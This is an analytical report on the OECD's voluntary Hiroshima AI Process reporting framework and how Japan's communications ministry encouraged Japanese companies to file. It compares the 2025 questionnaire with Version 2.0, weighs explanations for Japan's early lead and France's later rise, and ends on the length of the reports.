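# Japan's communications ministry and Japanese companies' reports under the OECD Hiroshima AI Process framework

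## The code of conduct and how a company reports on it

The Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) is an effort by the Group of Seven (G7), a club of large industrial democracies, to agree on rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It began in 2023 under Japan's G7 presidency and produced a voluntary Code of Conduct, which lists 11 actions for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, opened a Reporting Framework for the Code. This is a questionnaire in which an organisation describes how it follows the 11 actions, and the OECD publishes the answers online under the organisation's name.

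Of the 25 reports published in 2025, nine came from Japanese companies, more than from companies in any other country, according to the OECD's public list of submitted reports. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which leads the country's work on the Hiroshima AI Process, has promoted the scheme to them. A report's value depends on the questions and on what happens to the answers, and the G7 settled most of this in 2023 and 2024.

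### From a summit to a questionnaire

The process started on 20 May 2023, when the G7 leaders, meeting in Hiroshima, issued a communiqué telling their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI before the end of the year, together with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), another intergovernmental group. The leaders suggested that the group discuss governance, copyright and other intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reprints the passage in *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), its guide for organisations that want to file a report.

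The Code of Conduct followed on 30 October 2023, when the European Commission published the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023). In December, the G7 endorsed it as part of a package that also included guiding principles, an OECD report on generative AI and plans for joint projects.

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* runs to eight pages. Action 1 takes up the most room. It calls on developers to identify, evaluate and reduce risks over the whole life of a system, with outside testers as well as their own, and it names the dangers that testers should have in mind. Among them are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, interference with critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves or train other models, harmful bias and disinformation.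 The other actions are shorter:

- Action 2: find and fix vulnerabilities and misuse after release.
- Action 3: report publicly what a system can and cannot do.
- Action 4: share information about incidents.
- Action 5: adopt and disclose policies for governance and risk management.
- Action 6: invest in security, including the protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
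- Action 7: help users to recognise AI-generated content, for instance by watermarks.
- Action 8: give priority to research on safety and social risks.
- Action 9: build AI for problems such as climate change, health and education.
- Action 10: develop and adopt international technical standards.
- Action 11: manage the quality of input data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The Code offers "voluntary guidance" and is not binding. It usually uses the verb "should", and each country may implement the actions in its own way. But in the same text, the G7 governments committed to propose "monitoring tools and mechanisms to help organizations stay accountable".

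Italy inherited that commitment when it took over the presidency in 2024. At a meeting in March, technology ministers agreed to explore ways of monitoring how organisations apply the Code, according to the UK government's *G7 ministerial declaration deployment of AI and innovation*. They turned to the OECD to work out how. A task force of 17 organisations advised on the questions. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists the members, which are mostly AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and two Japanese companies, NEC and NTT. All six later filed reports answering the questions they had helped to shape.

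The OECD tested a draft of the reporting framework between 19 July and 6 September 2024. Twenty organisations from ten countries, including Japan, took part, ranging from large technology companies to universities and firms that audit AI. The OECD kept their answers confidential so that they would speak freely. *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (OECD, 2024) reports that participants liked the draft's breadth and its close fit with the Code. They also found it repetitive, and fourteen of the twenty wanted overlapping questions merged. Twelve asked for clearer instructions, such as word limits and sample answers, and nine wanted explanations of terms like "advanced AI systems" and "unreasonable risks". Four worried about having to disclose confidential or commercially sensitive information.

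The G7 (2024) ministers met again at Cernobbio on 15 October, discussed these findings and set the end of the year as their target. They met it, and the framework opened on 7 February 2025. The OECD (2025) announced that thirteen companies, seven of them Japanese, had by then pledged to file reports. It asked for the first reports by 15 April 2025 and has accepted submissions on a rolling basis since.

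### Filing a report

Under the rules for the first reporting cycle, in 2025, the OECD accepted reports from organisations in any country that belonged to the OECD or GPAI, or had signed up to the OECD's 2019 Recommendation on AI, a statement of general principles. The organisation filled in the form online, answered every question and attested that the information was accurate to the best of its knowledge.

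The form, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, originally had 39 questions in seven sections, each linked to certain actions of the Code. The May 2026 revision, Version 2.0, kept the sections and their links to the Code. The table also gives the number of questions in that version.

| Section | Actions of the Code | Questions, 2025 | Questions, Version 2.0 |
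|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | 1, 4, 6, 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 2. Risk management and information security | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | 8 | 8 |
| 3. Transparency reporting on advanced AI systems | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 5 | 6 |
| 4. Organisational governance, incident management and transparency | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 8 | 5 |
| 5. Content authentication and provenance | 7, 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 6. Research and investment in safety | 1, 7, 8 | 4 | 2 |
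| 7. Advancing human and global interests | 9 | 4 | 2 |

The figure of 39 is low because many questions have several parts. Question 1e, for instance, covers the measures a company uses to evaluate risk, the channels through which outsiders can report a vulnerability, and any rewards for doing so. Only question 1d, on whether the organisation uses incident reports to identify risks, had a yes-or-no answer. Companies answered the rest in free text and could write anything from a sentence to several pages.

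Some of the questions follow the Code almost word for word. Question 1a asks how the organisation defines or classifies AI risks, "such as unreasonable risks". The phrase comes from Action 1, under which testing should ensure that systems do not pose such risks. The form did not define it, although the pilot participants had asked for an explanation. Question 2g covers security under Action 6, and one of its five parts asks, "Does your organization have an insider threat detection program?" Question 5b, under Actions 7 and 10, asks whether the organisation labels or watermarks AI-generated content and whether it follows international standards in doing so.

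The OECD publishes each report in full. Under the first-cycle rules, the reporting organisation was also included under the HAIP Brand, a logo that the G7 leaders had promised in June 2024. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the logo combines a cherry blossom for Japan's G7 presidency, an olive tree for Italy's, and roots shaped like a neural network.

The OECD is a little unclear about how firmly it expects yearly updates. Its launch announcement said that organisations were "welcome" to update their reports annually, but the detailed rules required them to complete the questionnaire at least every 12 months. The OECD could remove an organisation from the brand page if it did not. Old reports stay on the register when new ones are added, so anyone can compare Fujitsu's report of April 2025 with its report of 2026.

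### What the OECD does not check

In the first cycle, OECD staff checked that the organisation came from an eligible country, that it had answered all the questions and that its links worked, but they did not assess the substance of its answers. The OECD repeated these rules on the page for its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The register now carries a more explicit notice that the OECD "does not review, screen, verify, or redact the content of submissions" before publication and that the organisation alone is responsible for their accuracy.

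A listing is therefore not an endorsement of a company's practices or AI systems, or a certification that the company complies with the Code of Conduct. Taking part does not count as compliance with any other framework either.

The rules contain one sanction for false reports, which is that the OECD may delist an organisation that gave information it did not believe to be accurate or acted inconsistently with its submission. The OECD may also ask for supporting material, which stays private. But it does not routinely check the substance of reports, so the evidence for a delisting would presumably have to come from outside, for example from a journalist or a former employee. The OECD describes the framework as a way to monitor how organisations apply the Code. In practice, the framework collects and publishes organisations' statements about themselves in a common format, and readers have to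 check them.

### Version 2.0

The OECD released Version 2.0 of the reporting form in Paris on 28 May 2026, alongside a G7 ministerial meeting under the French presidency. The original form had suited large developers with staff to write long answers. The OECD (2026) wanted the new one to reach "the broader ecosystem of AI developers and deployers", particularly small and medium-sized firms. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI application, whether or not it built it, such as a hospital that runs a purchased diagnostic tool. More than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new form by the release date.

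The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* begins by asking respondents whether they develop models, develop applications or deploy them; they may tick more than one role. Symbols beside each question show which roles the OECD recommends it for. The OECD recommends 22 of the 31 numbered questions for deployers, and recommends the question about the sources of training data only for model developers. Several questions on cybersecurity also have a box for organisations that have delegated the matter by contract to their model or infrastructure supplier, an answer that would fit many small firms.

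Most questions now combine tick boxes with written answers. In 2025, for example, question 1a gave companies an empty field, and each had to decide for itself what a definition of AI risk should look like. In Version 2.0, a company can tick boxes to say that it keeps its own classification of risks, has set thresholds of dangerous capability beyond which extra safeguards apply, follows an outside framework (which it then names), or consults outside experts. It can also tick "other".

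The next question, 1A, is new and requires a written answer. The company must explain at what point a severe risk, if nobody reduced it, would become "unreasonable". The OECD has still not defined this term, which puzzled participants in the pilot. A footnote suggests basing the threshold on the model's capabilities, or on how serious, widespread and reversible the harm would be. A company without formal thresholds may instead describe how it makes such decisions.

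The old yes-or-no question about incident reports is now one box in a long list of practices under question 2, but a separate item, 2.B, requires the company to describe how it uses such reports to spot new problems, revise its risk assessments and correct faults. Version 2.0 is easier to fill in at some points and more demanding at others. It has eight fewer numbered questions, but the options and follow-ups make it a much longer document. Tick boxes make it easy to count how many companies hire outside testers, for example, which would have meant reading every report in the first cycle. They also let a company claim a practice without describing it where no written answer is compulsory.

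Some topics have also changed. Question 14 covers the controls a company applies to agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and act with some autonomy and use software tools. Such controls include limits on the tools an agent may use or a way for people to interrupt it. Question 20, on publishing statistics about how people use AI, comes from commitments made at New Delhi. Other topics are less prominent. Two of the original questions referred to the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals, but the new form refers to "societal or public benefits" instead. In the list of research areas, "data quality and representativeness" and "information integrity" have replaced "bias and disinformation".

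Reports under Version 2.0 make up the second cycle. The OECD (2026) encouraged organisations to file by 1 September 2026 to be included in its next analysis, but it continues to accept reports after that date. On the register as of 30 November 2026, 31 of the year's 35 reports have the same publication date, 2 October, although the OECD assigns about half of them to the second quarter. The publication date is therefore a poor guide to when a company filed its second-cycle report.

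## What the ministry did to bring companies in

On 7 February 2025, the day the OECD opened the Reporting Framework, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications named seven Japanese companies that had "expressed their intention to participate". Three of them, KDDI, NTT and SoftBank, are telecommunications groups. Fujitsu and NEC sell computer systems and services, Rakuten runs online shopping and financial services, and Preferred Networks is a smaller firm that develops its own large language models. In its notice, *Launch of the “Reporting Framework” for the International Code of Conduct* (2025), the ministry said that other organisations could also take part. All seven had filed reports by the end of April.

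Much of the persuading presumably happened before that day, during 2024, since large companies rarely agree quickly to publish an account of how they manage risk. NEC and NTT had sat on the OECD's task force. The ministry did not explain in its notice how the other five came to join.

### The Friends Group and its partners

Three weeks later, on 27 and 28 February, the ministry held the first face-to-face meeting of the Friends Group, the countries that support the Hiroshima AI Process. Prime Minister Kishida had launched the group in May 2024. Officials from about 40 countries and regions attended the meeting in Tokyo, and Prime Minister Ishiba greeted them by video. The ministry wanted closer ties with developing countries. It also wanted AI developers in every member country to file reports, so that the Code of Conduct would have some practical effect. Its slides, *広島ＡＩプロセス等の国際動向* (2025),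 list both aims.

At the same meeting the ministry announced the Partners' Community, a voluntary body of companies, international organisations and civil society groups that support the Friends Group's work. Its stated purpose includes encouraging developers to report. Members attend Friends Group meetings and give information to the governments in that group. Membership involves no fees or other obligations.

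Sixteen organisations joined the community at the start. Twelve were companies, made up of the seven Japanese firms from the launch-day notice plus Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. The other four were the OECD, the World Bank, Japan's development agency JICA and SaferAI, a French non-profit. All twelve companies published reports in 2025, but the seven Japanese ones had committed themselves before the community existed, so the community probably brought together companies that were already willing.

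The community had 23 members by July 2025 and 38 by March 2026, according to the ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026). The number of reports grew much more slowly, from 19 at the end of April 2025 to 25 at the end of the year, and was still 25 on 1 May 2026. Membership is free and some members do not develop AI, whereas preparing a report takes substantial work.

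Not all the partners think voluntary reporting is enough. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American non-profit and one of the partners, welcomed the first reports. But in June 2025 it told the G7 leaders that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights" and asked for enforceable rules. It reprints the statement on its page *Hiroshima AI Process*.

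### Yoichi Iida and the Tokyo events

The most visible promoter of the scheme was Yoichi Iida. *Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework* (Teramura and Iida, 2025), a set of slides, lists him on its title page as special policy adviser to the minister, chair of the OECD's Digital Policy Committee and chair of the Friends Group. Iida could therefore approach Japanese companies on the ministry's behalf and carry their complaints to the OECD. These positions also gave him a stake in the scheme's success, so his accounts of how well it was going were not independent.

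Two people from the ministry took part in a public discussion in Tokyo on 28 July 2025. Imagawa, a senior official, opened it with a slide showing Japan's part in international AI rules, from a G7 meeting in Takamatsu in 2016 to the new framework. Iida then joined a panel with representatives of Microsoft Japan, NEC and Preferred Networks.

The moderator was Arisa Ema, an AI governance researcher at the University of Tokyo, who had interviewed people at eleven of the companies that filed reports. In her slides, *広島AIプロセス(HAIP)報告枠組みとは* (江間, 2025), Ema reported that companies were unsure whether the questions concerned a particular AI system or the company's general policy. They also feared that outsiders would use the reports to score or rank them, and wanted the scheme to remain voluntary and free of evaluation. Ema thought the framework might in practice become the standard for AI disclosure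 in Japan.

Iida, the ministry's adviser, passed on many of these complaints in November, in slides for a study group on internet governance. Some staff had found it hard to convince their superiors that a report was worthwhile, partly because few people had heard of the Hiroshima AI Process. The slides also included OECD figures from when 20 reports had been published. By then, users had created more than 140 accounts on the reporting site and begun more than 20 further reports. Only five more appeared by the end of the year, so it seems that many organisations looked at the form and went no further, at least for the time being.

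The largest event for companies that might file reports took place on 27 November 2025. The University of Tokyo and the Japan Deep Learning Association, an industry body, organised it with support from the ministry, the Cabinet Office and Japan's AI Safety Institute. Eight companies that had filed reports gave one-minute talks about the experience. *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency*, an account of the event by the university's Tokyo College, summarises Iida's case for taking part, which was that voluntary reports give users, markets and policymakers access to safety information and that the resulting trust is good for business.

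Iida also announced that the industrial group Hitachi and the Japanese AI company ABEJA had joined the original seven. He said that participants at an OECD meeting in Paris had praised the increase. He hoped that the framework would become a global standard, and that the next Friends Group meeting would introduce it to more countries. But he acknowledged that having to write the reports in English placed a considerable burden on Japanese companies. He thanked Ema's team for a Japanese-language handbook that made the work easier.

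### The University of Tokyo handbook

Ema wrote the *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* (2025) with Fumiko Kudo of the University of Osaka and Toshiya Jitsuzumi of Chuo University, and they released it on the day of the event. Its supporters include the ministry, the OECD and companies that had already filed reports. The handbook is mostly about how a company can organise the work. Half of it is for executives, who have to decide whether to take part, and half is for the staff who would then write the report.

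Staff first choose a coordinator and collect what the company has already published, such as its AI policies and annual reports. They decide whether the report will cover a single model, a service or the whole organisation. Different departments then draft the sections they know best, and the coordinator reconciles the drafts and gets management's approval. Once the report is submitted, the company is advised to tie the annual update to an internal review or audit it already carries out.

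The accompanying spreadsheet has two sample answers for each question, a common one that might suit many companies and a more detailed one. It also has space for the name of the responsible employee and a deadline. The samples are generalised from reports filed in April 2025 and come with a warning that they are not definitive. Companies are told to write "Not yet implemented" where that is true, and to add some background or a timetable, instead of leaving a gap. A company that followed this advice would publish some of its own weaknesses, and since nobody has checked the reports, these admissions may be the most useful information in them.

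### The website and the 2026 Action Plan

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications also promoted the scheme on its website. On its *Reporting Framework* page, the ministry says that companies found the reporting process useful internally for building skills and coordinating departments. It also links to the OECD's analysis of the reports. The page does not cover the difficulties Iida described in his slides. Between early December 2025 and mid-February 2026, the ministry added testimonials from organisations that had submitted reports. Ema had told the November audience that appearing on the ministry's website could itself be an incentive for companies.

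The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group met again in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026, when it had 66 members, up from 56 in May 2025. The meeting ended with an Action Plan for the following year, which the group agreed to carry out "on a voluntary basis". The ministry's one-page summary, *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要*, lists who is responsible for each activity.

The OECD, the Japanese ministry and Thailand's foreign ministry are responsible for the most relevant activity, a series of workshops on the Reporting Framework and the OECD's AI principles. A larger group, including Fujitsu, KDDI, NTT and Rakuten, will share information about AI governance through seminars and a website. The ministry will also work with Singapore's media and technology regulator and Fayston Preparatory School, a Korean school that filed a report in 2025, on how the framework fits with national rules. Other parts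 of the plan cover AI training and the use of AI for social problems. The summary sets no target for the number of reports from Japan or elsewhere. By this stage the ministry was giving at least as much attention to other countries as to Japanese companies.

### The ministry's own guide

In June 2026 the ministry published its own guide for organisations preparing a first report. The guide goes through the form question by question and uses past reports to show what others have written. Its glossary covers terms such as "red-teaming" (testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would) and the main laws and standards. The ministry distinguishes the guide from the university handbook, which the ministry describes as being about the purpose of reporting and the process inside a company.

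The OECD released Version 2.0 of the form the month before the ministry published its guide, which was based on the original questions and answers to them. The ministry warned readers about the differences between the versions and argued that the earlier reports were still useful to learn from.

The ministry's one-page summary of the guide lists the four aids that come with each question: a translation, an explanation of the question's intent, a description of past answers and a set of suggested elements. For example, in question 1a of the original form, on how an organisation defines or classifies AI risks, the ministry translates "unreasonable risks" literally, as 不合理なリスク (*fugōri na risuku*). It explains that the company should set out the criteria it uses and the resulting categories.

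According to the ministry's description of past answers, some organisations sorted risks by severity, based on likely impact and probability. Others sorted them by type, such as threats to privacy or false information. Many set thresholds between risk levels, and some used their own scorecards or referred to laws to do so. The suggested elements follow from these answers and include dividing risks into prohibited, high, medium and low, or separating unreasonable risks from foreseeable ones. A company might also cite an outside source for its categories, such as the European Union's AI Act, the risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST or the Japanese government's AI Guidelines for Business.

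This would help an employee who has never seen the form and has to work in a second language. But the ministry never explains the hardest part, which is what makes a risk "unreasonable". The glossary has an entry for "systemic risk" but none for this term. Naohiro Furukawa, who wrote ABEJA's report, had told the November audience that he found the expression difficult to interpret. Newcomers will need help with it because they have to write about it in Version 2.0.

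The suggested elements may also make reports more alike, although this is an inference from how the guide works and nobody has yet shown that it happens. A company that had never classified its AI risks could quickly produce a respectable answer by adopting the four levels and naming two of the frameworks. That answer might look much like one from a company that has used such a scale for years.

The danger is greater where the suggestions are more specific. On intellectual property, the ministry proposes that a company might describe how it respects robots.txt, a file website owners can use to ask automated programs to stay away, or how it stops a model from supplying extracts from song lyrics and books. On insider threats, it suggests audit logs and software that looks for unusual user behaviour. These are sensible measures, but a reader cannot tell whether a company that reports them already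 had them or found them in the guide.

The ministry acknowledges that some organisations do not follow every good practice. Under the question about outside experts, for example, it notes that some had used none, which might make it easier for a newcomer to admit the same. The tick boxes in Version 2.0 will make answers more uniform with or without the guide, so any influence the guide has should be easiest to see in the written parts.

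### Incentives and pressure

All these documents show the ministry promoting the scheme, but none mentions a subsidy, a public procurement advantage or a penalty for companies that stay out. The ministry stated that the Partners' Community creates no obligations. Japan's 2025 AI law contains no penalties either, as Ema noted in July, although companies are expected to cooperate with government inquiries. She told the November audience that a report under the framework does not in itself count as compliance with that law, though it could help a company prepare.

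In guidelines adopted under the AI law in December 2025, the government asks businesses to draw on international norms when they develop and provide AI. A company could reasonably see a report as one way to show that it does so, but the guidelines, too, rely on voluntary effort. The ministry itself offers only reputational benefits, such as a mention in a notice or a testimonial on its website.

Private persuasion is harder to rule out, because the original seven companies had agreed to take part before the public campaign began. The clearest record of a direct invitation is Furukawa's statement that Ema, who is outside the ministry, had invited ABEJA to take part. These documents give no figure for spending on recruiting companies, but this is only weak evidence that the ministry spent nothing, because ministries set out their spending in budget papers and not usually in notices or conference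 slides.

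## Why so many Japanese companies filed

By the end of April 2025 the OECD had published 19 reports, seven of them from Japanese companies and six from American ones. The ministry had named the same seven Japanese companies on launch day, and their reports all appeared between 11 and 23 April. Hitachi and ABEJA followed in November, bringing Japan's total to nine of 24 reports, compared with seven for the United States.

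The table counts the reports on the OECD's register as of 30 November 2026. The 2025 columns are running totals for the first cycle, and the last column covers only the second cycle.

| Country | End of April 2025 | Late November 2025 | End of 2025 | Second cycle, to 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 7 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Germany | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Canada | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
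| South Korea | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Israel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Denmark | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| India | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| France | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 19 | 24 | 25 | 35 |

Japan's lead over the United States in 2025 was never more than two reports, so one or two companies could have erased it. The contrast is sharper with Britain, France and Italy, which are also in the G7 but had no companies file that year. A good explanation for the Japanese reports should also fit the lack of reports from those three countries.

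### The University of Tokyo interviews

The fullest evidence on motives comes from interviews with 11 of the first 19 filers in April and May 2025, described in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025). The 11 were all seven Japanese companies that had filed by then, plus Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce.

The researchers interviewed the companies online for 30 to 45 minutes each, usually speaking with the one or two people who had drafted the report. They promised anonymity and asked interviewees to speak for themselves rather than their employers, which should have made the answers franker. But some companies had to share a session, and in a few cases the only interviewee worked at the company's Japanese branch.

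The researchers could not interview the other eight organisations, in some cases because nobody replied. These were Anthropic and West Lake in the United States, TELUS in Canada, ai21 in Israel, Fayston Preparatory School in Korea, MGOIT in Romania, and KYP.ai and Data Privacy and AI in Germany. Anthropic seems to have agreed later, since the July slides by Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), *Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework*, thank it for an interview. Even so, they interviewed only Japanese and American companies. The study also leaves out organisations that decided against filing, as Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, their review for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank.

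Ema and colleagues sorted the motives by the readers each company had in mind, and found five groups:

- International bodies: companies wanted the G7 and the OECD to see that they followed emerging norms, and some hoped that one report could eventually serve several national laws.
- Policymakers: companies wanted to look ready for regulation and to have some influence over it.
- Business customers and technical partners: a report could help a customer choose a supplier or settle who is responsible for which risk.
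- The general public: this group included shareholders and students looking for jobs.
- The company's own staff: departments had to agree on what the company was doing about AI before anyone could write it down.

The researchers do not say how many companies gave each reason, or whether the Japanese companies' reasons differed from the American companies'. None of the sample questions they print is about who first approached the company about filing, so an interviewee could have answered them all fully without mentioning the ministry.

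Several Japanese companies in particular had great difficulty explaining the exercise to other departments and coordinating their answers. According to the July slides, internal approval was also a particular hurdle in Japan, and the deadline clashed with the end of the Japanese fiscal year in March. Some companies mostly rearranged what they had already published, while others had to collect new information and write new documents.

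On 3 June the researchers presented their findings at a meeting in Tokyo. Most of the interviewees came, along with officials from the ministry, the Cabinet Office and the AI Safety Institute, and Iida gave the opening remarks. The researchers also showed a set of evaluation criteria and a sample ranking of the reports, to which some participants objected strongly. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, which bars participants from revealing who said what, so it is not known which companies objected. Ema and colleagues later wrote that many companies opposed any ranking that ignored differences between business models.

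The researchers eventually came to a similar view. They argued that if reports were scored, companies would write them to raise their scores, and fewer companies would take part. In their view, a report should instead earn a company "credit for transparency efforts". This would suit a company that wants recognition for taking part but does not want to rank below its competitors.

### What the companies said in public

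Eight companies gave one-minute talks at the Tokyo event on 27 November 2025. The organisers assigned each company one of three questions, on motives, benefits or working methods, so only NEC, SoftBank and ABEJA spoke directly about why they had joined. Tokyo College summarises all eight talks.

NEC's Miho Naganuma gave the most specific reasons. She expected the scheme to align with future Japanese policy, because the OECD is influential and Japanese officials were closely involved. NEC therefore wanted industry to influence the rules while they were still being developed. NEC has customers in many countries, so it also wanted a common international vocabulary for AI governance.

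Shinichi Kudo of SoftBank said that generative AI had spread faster than attention to its safety and transparency, and that the scheme addressed this directly. Any participating company could have given that reason. Furukawa of ABEJA said that Ema's invitation prompted the company to file. He had handled AI governance there alone since 2020, and writing the report made him notice things he had overlooked.

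The next speakers described benefits. Muneki Nemoto said that NTT had received more enquiries from institutional investors, in Japan and abroad, and more requests for advice from global companies. He linked these to NTT's publicity for its AI governance work, such as talks at events, so it is unclear how much the report itself contributed. Akitsugu Ito said that the exercise gave people in separate parts of the Rakuten group a shared picture of its AI work and showed them that many of their existing IT controls could be extended to AI.

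Koichi Takagi of KDDI said he saved time by replacing "your organization" in each question with KDDI's name and having ChatGPT and similar tools write a first draft, which colleagues then checked and corrected. He said this worked well because completing the form mainly involves reorganising information a company has already made public. Momoko Hosono described a harder job at Fujitsu, where she had to reconcile the views of the research, ethics, quality and security departments and of overseas offices.

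These accounts come from people who had reason to be positive, at an event intended to help more companies file. Ema helped produce most of this evidence. Her team organised the event, and she led the interviews and recruited ABEJA. That gave her unusually good access to the companies, but she was also promoting the scheme she was studying. NTT and Rakuten may also have discovered the benefits they described after filing, rather than filing because of them. Hitachi and Preferred Networks did not speak at the event.

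### Weighing the explanations

Japanese companies had to write their reports in English, get approval from many departments and do much of the work at the end of the fiscal year. Large companies have the resources to fill in a questionnaire, and KDDI's method reduced the work, but ease of filing does not explain Japan's lead. If ease had decided who filed, British companies should have had an advantage because they already work in English.

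Reputation is a more plausible motive, although in early 2025 the benefit was still mostly a hope. Several of the people Ema's team interviewed said that neither their colleagues nor outsiders understood the scheme well. One thought companies would have a strong incentive to take part if investors came to value it. In Bogen and colleagues' survey of people who work on AI, about half of the 110 respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. Bogen and colleagues also note that outsiders find it hard to tell from the reports which companies have stronger practices, which limits the reward for having them. Reputation alone does not explain why so many Japanese companies filed, since a French bank or a British telecoms company could have hoped for the same publicity.

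Japan's AI law probably gave Japanese companies one more reason to care about what the government wanted, as Naganuma's remarks suggest. The timing fits loosely. Parliament passed the law on 28 May 2025, about a month after the first seven reports appeared, so those companies were writing while the bill was under debate. Hitachi and ABEJA filed about two months after the law took full effect in September. But filing a report does not satisfy the law, which has no penalties, and thousands of other Japanese businesses faced the same law without filing. French and Italian companies were preparing for a much stricter law, the European Union's AI Act, and did not file, perhaps because they saw little use for a voluntary report when binding duties were on the way.

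NEC and NTT had their own reason to file. Both had sat on the task force that advised the OECD on the questions, so declining to answer them would have looked odd. Yet Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 task force members had filed by late November 2025. Those that had not filed included Meta, Databricks, Mistral AI and the two Italian members, Leonardo and iGenius. Advising on the questions therefore left filing far from certain, and this reason applies to only two of Japan's nine companies.

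Another reason is national pride, or at least a sense of national ownership. The process is named after a Japanese city, and Japan's government treats it as a diplomatic achievement. Nemoto told the November audience that the scheme had raised Japan's international standing, thanks partly to the government, and that NTT had joined the discussions in that spirit. But Italy held the G7 presidency in 2024, when the group developed the reporting framework, and no Italian company had filed by the end of November 2026. Italy's part in the process was evidently not enough for its companies to file without being prompted.

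The remaining explanation, the ministry's promotion, fits the 2025 figures best. Every company it named in February had filed by the end of April. The ministry also regulates telecommunications in Japan. Several of these companies (KDDI, NTT, SoftBank and Rakuten) run mobile networks, so they had reason to stay on good terms with the ministry even if it never pressed them to file. No company has said that the ministry pressed it.

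The most likely explanation is that officials, and perhaps academics close to them, brought together a small group of large companies during 2024, and that these companies had enough reasons of their own to agree. This is an inference, since nobody has published an account of those conversations. The explanation fits the two companies that joined in November less well. An academic invited ABEJA, and Hitachi's reasons are unknown.

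### The second cycle

By 30 November 2026, only two Japanese companies had filed for the first time in the second cycle: Ubie, a health technology company, and Cognisant LLC. This suggests that the ministry's efforts had not created a steady flow of Japanese reports, which should have brought many more newcomers. Six of the nine earlier companies had filed again: Fujitsu, Hitachi, KDDI, NEC, NTT and Rakuten. SoftBank, Preferred Networks and ABEJA had not, but they could still file, and ABEJA's first report was only a year old.

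Japanese companies were about as likely to file again as others. Five of the seven American filers from 2025 returned, counting a row with no company name that is almost certainly Google's, as did five of the nine from other countries. The difference was in recruiting new filers, and ten of the 19 organisations that filed for the first time were French.

When the G7's digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May, State Minister Noriko Horiuchi said that the revision of the form should be used to bring in smaller companies, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026). The ministry published its guide only in June, and five months may be too short for a company that has never filed a report. But the figures so far suggest that Japan led in 2025 because the ministry ran one successful round of recruitment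 among large companies, and that it has not yet had the same success with smaller ones.

The pledges made for Version 2.0 were also less reliable than those of 2025. When the new form came out on 28 May, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications counted 57 organisations that had promised to use it. Comparing the OECD's list of names with the register suggests that about 21 of them, a little over a third, had filed six months later. Four of the seven Japanese companies on the list filed, while SoftBank, Preferred Networks and ABEJA did not. Four other Japanese companies, NTT, Hitachi, Ubie and Cognisant, filed without being on the list.

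France went from no reports in 2025 to ten, the kind of increase its government had sought. The French government's *Présidence française du G7 filière numérique* (2026), a press kit for the Paris meeting, lists speeding up the Hiroshima AI Process, by getting developers to publish how they manage risk, among the aims of its G7 presidency. French companies were the largest group among those that pledged in May, and seven of the ten that later filed had made pledges. Somebody had evidently approached them before the new form was public. The press kit does not describe how, and it may have been the OECD or Tech7, the industry group that organised the launch event, that did so.

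The new form is the main rival explanation. It may have helped French companies keep their promises, but it does not explain why so many of the promises came from French companies. The form is easier to complete and better suited to small companies and to organisations that use AI without developing it, such as RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. However, it became available everywhere on the same day, and six months later Britain and Italy still had no reports and the American total had not changed. The total for Canada, which held the presidency in 2025 and wrote a toolkit that points small businesses towards the framework, rose from two reports to four.

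Government support was not enough either. France helped to host the launch of the original framework in February 2025, according to the OECD's *Launch of the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025), but no French company filed that year. Many reports came from Japan in 2025 and from France in 2026, in both cases after named companies had made commitments before the form opened. The French commitments were much weaker, however. Capgemini and Sopra Steria, two of the country's largest IT services companies, pledged in May but had not filed by the end of November. Mistral AI, which had helped to shape the original questions two years earlier, had not filed by then either.

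## How informative the reports are

The Japanese reports of 2025 are short. An annex to the Brookings review by Bogen and colleagues lists the length of each of the 24 reports available by late November. The median is 15 pages for the nine Japanese reports and 28 for the seven American ones. The Japanese reports range from 10 pages (ABEJA) to 18 (Hitachi and NEC), and the American ones from 10 (Anthropic) to 60 (Microsoft).

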